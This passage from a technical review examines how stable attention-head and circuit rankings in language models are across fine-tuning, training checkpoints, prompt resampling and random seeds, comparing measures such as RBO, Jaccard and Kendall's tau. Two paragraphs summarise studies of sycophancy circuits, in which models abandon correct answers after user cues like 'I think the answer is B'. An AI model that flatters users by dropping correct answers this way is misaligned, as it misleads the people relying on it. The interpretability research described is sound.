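RBO can distinguish the models because it depends on where the shared edges rank. Two long lists that share eight of their top ten edges can have an RBO anywhere from 0.26 to 0.98 at p = 0.9. If the shared edges fill the first eight places in the same order, RBO is at least 0.80. If different edges fill the first two places and the shared ones follow in the same order, the top ten places contribute 0.44 to RBO. Qwen's 0.53 therefore suggests that tuning changed its first few edges, while those of the other two models stayed largely the same.

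Ranks below 50 have almost no effect on RBO at p = 0.9, which is why Gemma can match Llama's RBO while sharing fewer edges at cut-offs of 50, 100 and 1,000.

Tau-b has the opposite weakness, because the top edges barely affect it. The models have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges, so at least 97% of pairs lie entirely outside the top 1,000. Even if tuning had scattered the top 1,000 edges at random through the list, tau-b would have fallen by only about 0.02. Qwen's higher tau-b means about 85% of its edge pairs kept their order, compared with 83% in Llama, and nearly all of these pairs involve edges with little influence on the output.

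Some of the agreement in the tail may also come from the prompts. Both versions of each model received the same text, so quirks in that sample could push their low scores in the same direction. Scoring the two versions on separate samples would show how much of the agreement remains.

Each measure supports a different claim about Qwen. Jaccard@10 shows that eight of the base model's top ten edges remain in the tuned model's top ten. RBO shows that the order or membership of the first few places changed. Jaccard@1,000 is useful to someone who wants to reuse a large circuit, since only about 520 of the base model's top 1,000 edges remain in the tuned model's top 1,000, compared with about 640 in Llama. Tau-b shows that the broad ordering of the whole network stayed similar, which is weak evidence about the circuit.

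The classification also depends on the cut-off k. Pandere and colleagues classified edge overlap at k = 50, where only Llama exceeded 0.6. They concluded that tuning had preserved Llama's wiring, and called the result for the other two models ambiguous. But Llama's checkpoints shared 38 of their top 50 edges, and one fewer would have lowered the Jaccard similarity to 0.587, below the threshold. At k = 10, all three models would have counted as high. At k = 1,000, Pandere and colleagues describe all three as low, although by their own thresholds the models fall in the middle band.

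### Signs and sizes

Head rankings agree less when the scores keep their signs, which puts heads that favour the prompt's answer at one end and heads that favour the remembered answer at the other. The Spearman correlations were 0.82–0.91 with absolute scores. With signed scores, they were 0.84 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen.

If ordinary noise explained the difference, two sets of normally distributed scores with a signed correlation of 0.65 would have absolute values that correlate at only about 0.4. The observed correlation between absolute values is higher, which suggests that tuning preserved the strength of each head's effect better than its direction, meaning which answer the effect supports. In a study of whether a model relies on its prompt, direction matters as much as strength.

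Most of the changes in direction probably involve heads with small scores. Only two or three heads per model switched sides on a separate measure of each head's role. Among edges that reached the top 50 in either version, 186 of 199 kept their sign across the three models.

The scoring formula made at least as much difference as the signs. The Spearman correlation between base and tuned heads was 0.92–0.94 when the score was based on the size of the gradient, but 0.46–0.70 when it was the gradient multiplied by the activation. A result that holds under only one formula therefore needs more evidence.

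Components can also change in strength without changing rank. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that include a user's opinion. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Selecting heads for their strength after tuning exaggerates the increase, because some will have scored highly by luck. A line fitted to the early heads gives a smaller increase, with a slope of 1.33.

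Another approach is to rank heads at one checkpoint and test them at another. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied cues such as "I think the answer is B", which can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples, which made it follow such cues in chat format. They then patched eight heads they had identified in Meta's separately tuned version of the same base. This reversed 54–73% of the changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. This kind of test shows directly whether a list of heads is still useful after further training, which no overlap score can do.

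Gupta and colleagues also found that the effect of cues usually grew during the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. In two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, they swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after this stage, in the six layers just below the first head that reads the cue. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved the strength of the effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Much of the change therefore came through attention in layers below the heads that read the cue, so comparing only those heads could have missed it.

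### Comparing a whole series

A researcher with more than two checkpoints has to choose which ones to compare. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can reveal sudden changes but miss slow drift. Suppose that at every checkpoint, a top-100 set loses five randomly chosen members and gains five components that have never been in it. Neighbouring sets always have a Jaccard similarity of 0.905, which looks very stable. After 20 steps, only about 36 of the original members remain, and the similarity between the first and last sets is 0.22.

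Comparing every checkpoint with the final one shows the drift, but it can make steady change look like convergence. In the same example, similarity to the final set rises from 0.22 at the start to 0.43 halfway through and 0.905 just before the end, although the rate of change never slows. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports a similar steady rise for circuits in models that were learning new facts, and interprets it as the circuits stabilising. The rise alone cannot establish that, and better evidence would be growing similarity between neighbouring checkpoints at equal intervals, like the shrinking changes that Wang and colleagues observed.

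The final checkpoint can also be an unusual reference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, through ten checkpoints, two of which came from short final training stages on carefully selected data. During these stages, accuracy on one multiple-choice task rose from 38% to 98%, and the components the model relied on became more consistent across examples. All the earlier checkpoints might look immature when compared with one from these stages.

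The amount of training between checkpoints matters as much as the choice of reference checkpoint. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B with the finished model. For heads that help produce the answer to a particular factual question, Jaccard similarity with the final model's set was only 0.2 even at the last snapshot. That snapshot came after 838 billion training tokens and the final model after 2,731 billion, so more than two thirds of the training lay between them. The paper describes the snapshot as the one just before the final model and interprets the low similarity as rapid turnover.

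A Jaccard similarity of 0.2 also means more overlap than it might seem. Two sets of about 99 heads, the number Hakimi and colleagues report by the end of training, would share 33 heads at that similarity, compared with about 10 by chance. The first snapshot had only 11 such heads, so its similarity to a final set of 99 could not exceed 0.11.

Checkpoints need to be much closer together early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that heads that repeat earlier patterns and heads that attend to the previous token formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in three models of about a billion parameters. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would miss their formation. Later changes can be slower. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) ranks heads by how much their attention varies between inputs. The ranking's correlation with the final ranking was 0.87–0.90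 a quarter of the way through training and 0.95–0.97 at the midpoint.

Selecting components at the end of training and tracing them backwards creates another bias. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces one head this way in a 160-million-parameter model. The share of attention that the head gave to a repeated word was 0.047 at step 512, 0.009 at step 2,000, 0.849 at step 3,000 and 0.934 at the end. This is a good way to learn when a known head became active, but it cannot identify heads that mattered early and later lost their role, as some did in Pythia. A study of turnover must therefore rank all the heads again at every checkpoint.

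Smoothing makes long curves easier to read but hides abrupt changes. Tigges and colleagues used a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.5. If similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.3 at one checkpoint and then returned to 0.9, the average would be 0.6 at that checkpoint and 0.75 and 0.825 at the next two. The drop would look half as deep, and the immediate recovery would look slow. Plotting the raw values along with the smoothed curve avoids this problem.

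Comparing every pair of checkpoints is the most informative option. Pythia's 154 checkpoints form 11,781 pairs, but most of the computing time goes into scoring the components, which needs to be done only once per checkpoint. If the components drift slowly, similarity falls gradually as the distance between checkpoints grows. If they change suddenly, the checkpoints form two groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them.

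### Reinforcement learning and reward models

In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking of heads made before reinforcement learning still holds as training proceeds. They ranked heads by the size of the training gradient, which indicates how strongly training would change a head rather than how much the head contributes to an answer. They planned to train only the top half of the heads, so they compared the top half at each later checkpoint with the initial top half. The overlap was 72–95% across two Qwen3 models and three kinds of task.

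Two random halves share 50% of their heads on average, so these figures overstate the agreement. Kuncheva's correction for chance turns 72% into 0.45 and 95% into 0.89. The lowest value came from the smaller model on instruction-following, where overlap was 87% after 200 steps, 72% after 400 and 91% after 600. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed this dip. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the dip, because separate samples of instruction-following prompts gave almost identical rankings before training (a Spearman correlation of 0.97), although the rankings may have become noisier during training.

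The type of training may also affect how much the set of important components changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that the set of newly important heads stayed fairly constant after training on worked examples but kept changing during reinforcement learning. The final sets from the two methods overlapped little, perhaps partly because the reinforcement-learning set was small.

No published study appears to have followed component rankings through the training of a reward model. Nadaf suggests monitoring during training as a natural next step for his library. Direct contributions would need particular care because they depend on both the components and the reward weights w. Developers often start w at random when they turn a language model into a reward model, so the earliest rankings would reflect random weights. During training, a component's score could change because w changed, even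 if the component's output stayed the same. Computing the contributions twice at every checkpoint, once with that checkpoint's w and once with the final w, would help separate the effect of changes in w from the effect of changes in the components.

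## How stable are component rankings across random seeds?

Papers often report that a result holds "across seeds", but a seed can control very different things:

| What the seed changes | Do component names still match? | Why the rankings can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts used to score one model | Yes | Sampling noise |
| The fine-tuning of one base model | Yes | Sampling noise and differences in training |
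| All of a network's initial weights | Not for heads within a layer | Sampling noise, differences in training and arbitrary numbering |

It isn't always clear whether a paper's seeds changed the model's weights or only the search for components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a circuit search with three seeds and finds Jaccard similarities between 0.8 and 1.0. The paper calls the seeds different initialisations, but they changed the search and its sample of prompts, not the model's weights. The result shows that the circuit is stable under resampling, but not whether a retrained model would have the same circuit.

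### How noise changes the order

An attribution score is an average over prompts, so it has a standard error, which is the standard deviation between prompts divided by the square root of their number. Suppose the true scores of two components differ by δ, and both measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. The difference between the measured scores then has a standard deviation of s√2, and the probability that a sample puts the components in the wrong order is

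P(swap) = Φ(−δ / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Two samples disagree about the order if exactly one of them gets it wrong, which has probability 2P(1 − P).

| Gap between true scores | One sample has the wrong order | Two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 47% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 36% | 46% |
| s | 24% | 36% |
| 2s | 8% | 14% |
| 3s | 1.7% | 3.3% |

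Suppose two edges in GPT-2 small have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, which is common under exact patching. With 100 prompts, the standard error s of each estimated score is about 0.05, the same as the gap between the true scores, so the edges are ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 540 prompts. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, in which case it would take more than 2,100.

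The formula assumes independent errors, but researchers usually score all components on the same prompts. If prompts that raise one component's score also tend to raise the other's, the errors partly cancel when the scores are compared. At δ = s, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the probability from 24% to 16%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 28%.

How much these swaps matter depends on where they happen and which measure is used. Suppose every score in the invented models A and E has a standard error of 0.2. Components e and f are on either side of the top-five cut-off. Their scores are 0.5 apart in A, where they swap 4% of the time, and 0.1 apart in E, where they swap 36% of the time. This swap lowers Jaccard@5 from 1 to 0.667 but lowers RBO at p = 0.9 by only 0.013.

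A top-weighted measure is therefore less sensitive to noise at the cut-off but more sensitive to noise at the top. In A, the scores of the first two components are 5 apart, and the components almost never swap. In E, their scores are as close together as those of e and f, and swapping them lowers RBO by 0.1. RBO stays high under resampling only if the leading scores are well separated.

Measures that use the scores can also stay high when the top-k set changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits weights to 75 features, rather than to model components, and repeats the fit on different samples of 2,000 prompts. The cosine similarity between the weight vectors was about 0.8 each time, but Jaccard@5 ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, so the samples shared two to four of their top five features. They shared 11 to 14 of their top 20.

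### Bootstrap frequencies and intervals for ranks

A researcher with one set of n prompts can estimate sampling noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing n prompts from the set with replacement, then recomputing the average scores and the ranking. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the spread across new samples of the same size. This needs no further model runs if the researcher has saved every component's score on every prompt.

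A component's selection frequency is the share of resamples in which it reaches the top k. Listing these frequencies is more informative than listing only the top k components, because it distinguishes a component that is always selected from one that barely reached the top k.

Bootstrap resamples also give an interval for each component's rank, such as the range containing the middle 95% of its bootstrap ranks. These intervals need careful interpretation because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy. A component in first place can only move down, so its bootstrap ranks will on average be worse than its original rank.

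Another method puts a component's rank between a + 1 and N − b, where a is the number of components with clearly higher scores, b is the number with clearly lower scores, and N is the total number of components. If each score has a standard error of 0.2, two independent scores differ clearly at the 5% level when they are more than 0.55 apart. Component e is fifth in both A and E. In A, four components are clearly higher and four clearly lower, so its rank is 5 or 6. In E, no component is clearly higher or lower, so its rank could be anything from 1 to 10. Correcting for the nine comparisons widens the interval in A to 5–8.

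### How much circuits change under resampling

Méloux and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how resampling affects circuits. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three tasks: filling in a name, choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun, and completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. They used EAP-IG to find circuits on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard similarity between the edges of pairs of circuits was 0.561 with bootstrapping, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases.

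These averages hide large differences between models and tasks. The bootstrap results were:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

GPT-2's perfect score on verb agreement raises the bootstrap average, which would be 0.50 without it. The paraphrase average excludes verb agreement. Over the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is even wider than in the published figures.

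Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. But a bootstrap sample and a new sample of the same size have about the same sampling error, so sampling noise alone should not make one much less stable than the other. The tests probably differed in some other way, such as the size or source of the datasets. The circuits' accuracy supports this, since on names, the circuits found in Llama-3.2-1B under bootstrapping disagreed with the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

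Changing the scoring method had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring formula, averaging method and patching method with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest Jaccard overlaps were 0.07 to 0.10. The circuit sizes imply that 0.071 on the names task is one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges, and that 0.086 on the later-year task is three shared edges between circuits of 10 and 28. Unequal sizes explain some of the low overlap, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can have a Jaccard of at most 0.36, but the smaller circuits still shared less than a third of their edges with the median one.

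Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 on verb agreement meets this threshold. The threshold is much stricter for some circuits than for others. Two lists of ten need about nine shared members on average to pass, while two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard of only 0.71. It also doesn't correct for chance overlap.

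### A stable core

Méloux and colleagues also point out that Jaccard counts all edges equally, and that a weighted measure might reveal a core of edges that stays stable while others change. Their selection frequencies support this. They extracted 330 circuits for the later-year task from GPT-2 small, varying both the data and the method. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges were ever selected, and 94 of these were in at least 30% of the circuits. The connection from the second-to-last MLP layer to the output was in 92%. The paper's table of frequencies lists four edges above 80%, although the figure caption gives seven.

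A high selection frequency across methods is stronger evidence than a high frequency under bootstrapping alone, because an error in one scoring formula would affect every resample. But a frequently selected edge isn't necessarily important. To show a stable core in the sense Méloux and colleagues suggest, a researcher would have to weight the edges by their scores or test how the common edges perform on their own.

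The size of the components also seems to matter. In *CircuitLens* (2026), Chen, Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads necessary for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model. They disabled each of its 784 heads separately and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text of 50 difficult problems, then subtracted half of the corresponding drop on 50 trivial ones. Three scans with resampled problems gave Jaccard similarities of 0.89–0.92 between the sets of selected heads, and the same 47 heads appeared in all three.

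The correlation between the scores from different scans was 0.9998, but one head in the first layer scored 4.8 times as high as the second-highest head, and that outlier alone could explain the high correlation. The Jaccard values are better evidence that the other heads were stable too.

In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues studied how ESM-3, a protein model, completes repeated segments of amino acids. They searched for a circuit on each of five subsets of the data and kept only components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. Of 180 heads, 149 (83%) passed, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 MLP neurons (36%). A neuron is a much smaller component than a head, just a single number inside an MLP layer, and many neurons ranked near the cut-off.

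Unstable membership doesn't necessarily make a circuit less useful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits in five Pythia models on a different draw of prompts than the one used to find them. Their accuracy was 99% to 102% of that on the original draw. Edges that appear in only some draws' circuits may be interchangeable or contribute very little.

Sampling noise can also affect cut-offs based on behaviour. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched a 160-million-parameter Pythia model for small sets of heads that determine its answer on at least 90% of prompts, among other thresholds. They then tested claims that one head fewer would be enough, using cases where no smaller set they had found met the threshold. With estimates from 100 prompts, they wrongly accepted 12% of these claims, and 38% of those where the best smaller set missed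 the threshold by at most two percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, the error rates were 3% and 15%.

The search procedure's estimates were wrong in 151 of 855 cases (18%). A search tries many sets and keeps the one that did best on its prompts, and that result is partly luck. Testing the chosen set on new prompts removes this bias.

### Fine-tuning the same base model again

Retraining a model from the same starting weights with a different seed tests whether a ranking depends on random variation in fine-tuning. There is very little evidence on this for component rankings, and no published study appears to have ranked the components of several reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Nadaf scored one copy each of Skywork and ArmoRM, so his results cannot separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its training run.

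The closest evidence comes from BERT, an older language model with 144 attention heads. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks, using five seeds per task. Each seed set the starting weights of a new output layer, much as a seed can set a reward model's starting reward weights.

They scored each head by the average absolute value of the gradient with respect to a switch that turns the head on or off. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring heads and MLP layers and recalculated the scores, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. They measured how well the five runs agreed on which heads survived using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

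Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. When each component is either kept or removed, kappa has the same formula as the measure Nogueira and colleagues use for feature selection, and all nine results are poor on their scale. If each run keeps half the heads, these values mean that two runs share about 58–66% of the heads they keep, compared with 50% by chance.

Prasanna and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the distribution of scores. At each step most heads had low scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well. The cut-off therefore fell in the tail, where small differences between runs determine which heads are kept. Because the remaining heads get new scores after each step, a chance difference in an early step can also affect which heads are removed later.

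Despite these results, the most important heads may stay the same between fine-tuning runs. Some components survived in all five runs, and for most tasks these contained only about 10–26% of the model's weights. A model with only these components lost about 10 points of performance on average. A study that compared only the top five or ten heads might have found much better agreement.

### What reward-model studies suggest about seeds

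Studies of reward models have measured how much rewards vary between seeds, but not how much component rankings vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward layers on the same frozen language model, Gemma-2B-IT, with the same preference data. The variance between the ten rewards for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may be harmless, because the overall level of the rewards is arbitrary.

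This design would be a low-compute way to start studying rankings. Because the language model is frozen, all ten reward models have the same components. If each reward layer is a single list of weights w, a researcher can save the output of every attention and MLP layer once, then multiply it by each of the ten versions of w. Any difference between the ten rankings on the same pairs would come from w. The design would not show how much rankings change when fine-tuning also alters the components, as it usually does.

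Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run ranked responses more similarly than those from different runs. When scoring 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave different responses the top score more than half the time. If component rankings follow the same pattern, they should be more stable when only the fine-tuning seed changes than when the pretraining seed also changes. This is only a reasonable guess, because models can assign similar rewards while using different components.

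Comparing weights directly would not show whether component rankings are stable, because different weight changes can have similar effects on a model's predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) uses 15 seeds to train adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model, to predict brain activity. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.93 under a shared output layer. The weight changes were almost unrelated because each adapter contains a matrix that starts at random and barely moves during training. Attribution scores measure effects, so they don't have this particular problem, but only an experiment can show how stable they are.

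A useful study would fine-tune one base model at least five times, which gives at least ten pairs of runs to compare. It would vary the starting reward weights, the order of the training data and the choice of training pairs in separate sets of runs to find out which of them matters. All runs should have similar accuracy and use the same test pairs. The study should save the scores for each test pair so that bootstrapping can estimate the sampling noise.

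At Nadaf's speed of ten seconds per preference pair, computing direct contributions for five reward models on 200 pairs would take less than three hours on one GPU. Patching every layer would take about 500 hours, so a patching experiment would probably have to use fewer pairs.

### Training from scratch

When the seed sets all the initial weights, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in layer 5 of one network may not correspond to head 3 in layer 5 of another. The 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small can appear in about 479 million orders.

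Comparing heads by name can hide perfect agreement. Suppose two copies of GPT-2 small are identical except that one has its heads randomly shuffled within each layer, and the ten most important heads are in ten different layers. The two top-ten lists would share fewer than one name on average (10/12), although the networks do exactly the same computation.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token began to form after about 1,000 training steps in every seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, but their positions varied across seeds.

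For this reason, stable head names across separately initialised networks should prompt a check. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer with four layers of four heads that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The paper reports that the six most important heads have the same names across five training seeds. Even if every network had the same number of important heads in each layer, independent numbering would produce this result only about once in 85 million tries. Probably, either the seeds did not change the initial weights or the runs shared something else that fixed the numbering. The result would then be evidence of stability under a different kind of seed.

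Networks can also represent the same information in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation of the residual stream. It predicts that, after correcting for this rotation, activation-based methods will transfer between seeds better than component ablations or weight-based attribution. A rotation alone does not change direct contributions, because rotating both w and a component's output preserves their product. The scores remain comparable, but a researcher still has to match components between seeds.

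### How similar are the heads of retrained models?

Bali and colleagues measured whether attention heads in one network have close counterparts in retrained versions. They tested 26 configurations of small GPT-like models, which varied in depth, number of heads, training algorithm and whether they had MLP layers. They trained each of the 24 configurations with two, four or eight layers 50 times and each of the two GPT-2 small configurations five times, for a total of 1,210 networks.

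They compared heads by their attention patterns, which show how much each token attends to each earlier one. For each prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between two heads' patterns, then averaged over 100 prompts. They matched each head in one network to the most similar head in the same layer of another. A head's stability is its similarity to its match, averaged over all the other networks.

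In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. Deeper models had a larger dip. Stability rose slightly when heads could match heads in any layer. Most best matches were still at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

The low point has no clear chance level to compare it with. A best match is the highest of eight similarities, so it will be fairly high even if none of the heads truly corresponds. Attention patterns also have a lot in common, since the first token can only attend to itself. This may partly explain why stability was higher for short prompts. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers do, which makes it easier to find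 a close match for them in another network.

The researchers also disabled each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. If that trend holds, the heads most likely to rank highly in those layers are also the hardest to find again in a retrained model. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so the trend is weak and of little use for judging any particular head.

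The training algorithm made a clearer difference. Replacing the common algorithm Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, substantially increased stability in models with 8 or 12 layers and in models without MLP layers, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two groups that train the same architecture with different algorithms may therefore find different levels of agreement between seeds, even if their models perform equally well.

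Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, but they used a different similarity measure for each, so the values are not directly comparable.

### Ranking after matching

The study by Bali and colleagues compares what heads attend to, not how much they contribute to an output, so it does not show whether head rankings are stable. To compare rankings, a researcher needs to match the heads across networks and then score them. Pairing each head with its best match is not enough, because two heads in one network can have the same best match in the other.

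Suppose a layer has three heads, x, y and z, and the corresponding layer in a retrained model has heads 1, 2 and 3. Their similarities and scores are:

| First network | Score | Similarity to head 1 | Similarity to head 2 | Similarity to head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| y | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| z | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the second network, heads 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 5 and 1. Head 1 is the best match for both x and y, head 2 is the best match for z, and head 3 is not the best match for any of them. If the researcher gives x, y and z the scores of their best matches, x and y tie at 2, while z gets 5 and moves from last place to first.

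One-to-one matching avoids this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity, which here pairs x with 1, y with 2 and z with 3. The second network's ranking becomes y, x, z, so only the first two heads have swapped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes using this algorithm to match features from sparse autoencoders, and it works the same way for heads.

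After renaming the heads, the researcher can use any of the measures for complete rankings. Some precautions help keep the result meaningful:

- The prompts for matching should be different from those for scoring, and the matching should not use the attribution scores. Pairing heads because they have similar scores would create the agreement that the comparison is supposed to test.
- Some heads have no good counterpart. In the example, z and head 3 have a similarity of only 0.45. A researcher can set a minimum similarity in advance and treat heads below it as missing from the other list, as in a comparison of truncated lists.
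- A random one-to-one matching within each layer shows how much agreement would remain without any correspondence between heads. Matching a network to itself on two sets of prompts should return almost every head to itself, and a failure to do so would mean the patterns are too noisy.

Attention patterns show where a head takes information from, but not what it writes to the residual stream, so two heads with the same pattern can have opposite effects on an output. Also comparing the heads' effects on a standard set of prompts would make matches between seeds more reliable.

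Networks sometimes divide the same computation differently among their components, so the components can't be matched one to one. He et al. studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in their seed. All ten were 91–99% accurate on the name-completion task. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a prompt with a different correct answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

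Succeeding on more than 90% of prompts required one head in two of the runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest successful set found had five heads. The best single head determined the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another. Renaming heads cannot remove these differences in how many are needed. Comparing how concentrated the scores are would detect the differences, while Jaccard at a fixed k would treat them as disagreement about which heads belong in the top k.

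Some of this variation may depend on when training stopped. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the share of prompts on which the best single head determined the answer fell from 93% to 29% late in training, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Two runs with different seeds may look different at their last checkpoints because they are at different points in a similar process. Comparing several late checkpoints from each run would help separate differences between seeds from changes within a run.

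Researchers can also avoid matching heads by comparing whole layers, or the total score of all heads with a known function, such as copying. These comparisons lose detail, but they don't depend on uncertain matches.

### Using seeds as a baseline

A difference between two models is evidence about the models only if it exceeds the difference between seeds of one model. For *K* seeds, *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines agreement as the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

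agreement = (1 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ similarity(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

Any of the similarity measures for rankings will do, as long as the comparison between models uses the same one with the same k or p.

As an example, suppose developers fine-tune one base model on two preference datasets to make reward models P and Q, with three seeds for each. A researcher ranks the 65 contributions in each run and computes RBO at p = 0.9:

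| Runs compared | RBO values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P with P | 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Q with Q | 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.74 |
| P with Q | nine values from 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.69 |

Two runs of P can have an RBO as low as 0.66. With only one run of each model, the researcher would not have known this, and might have concluded from an RBO of 0.63 between P and Q that the datasets led the models to use different components. The mean similarity within models is 0.72, only 0.03 higher than the mean between them, so the rankings give little reason to think the dataset matters. If the values between P and Q had ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, all of them would have been lower than any value within a model, and the difference would be hard to attribute to seeds.

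The values in such a table are not independent, because each run appears in several pairs. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the labels P and Q between whole runs and recalculating the gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the same idea for resampled data. It compares the Jaccard similarity between draws from the same input condition with the similarity between draws from different conditions, then shuffles the labels.

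With three runs per model, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value is 0.1 even when the two models separate completely. Four runs per model allow 35 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.03, and five runs allow 126 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.008.

The baseline runs must also vary whatever else could have made the two models differ. For two reward models built from the same base, runs with different fine-tuning seeds are the right baseline. If the base models came from separate pretraining runs, the baseline models must too, and the components ranked should be matched heads or whole layers.

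Developers often release only one run of a model. A researcher who cannot retrain it can still bootstrap the prompts, but this measures only the noise from sampling prompts. A difference between two models' rankings needs no explanation if it is no larger than this noise. A larger difference means the models differ, but the training seed could still be the cause.

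## Do similar rankings mean that two models work the same way?

A component ranking shows which parts of a model matter for an output, but not what those parts compute. The same heads can rank highly in two models but do different things in each, and two models can behave alike even if their top-ranked heads differ. Both are possible even when the models' rankings differ by more than the variation between seeds.

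### Overlap and faithfulness

Early studies often judged a new way of finding circuits by how many components its circuits shared with a known one. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues argued for testing faithfulness instead. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from an altered input:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is performance with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's performance on the original inputs and b′ is its performance on the altered ones. A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

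Leaving out a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful, but an overlap count gives every edge the same weight. On a verb-agreement task in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods succeeded with fewer because they gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which is necessary for this task.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. If the model solves two tasks in the same way, each circuit should work for both. The nodes of the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

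Node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks. Hanna and colleagues still advise against using overlap to predict faithfulness, because overlap is least reliable at moderate values, where a prediction would be most useful.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Low overlap can also be misleading. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that complete names correctly with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041, yet both have perfect accuracy.

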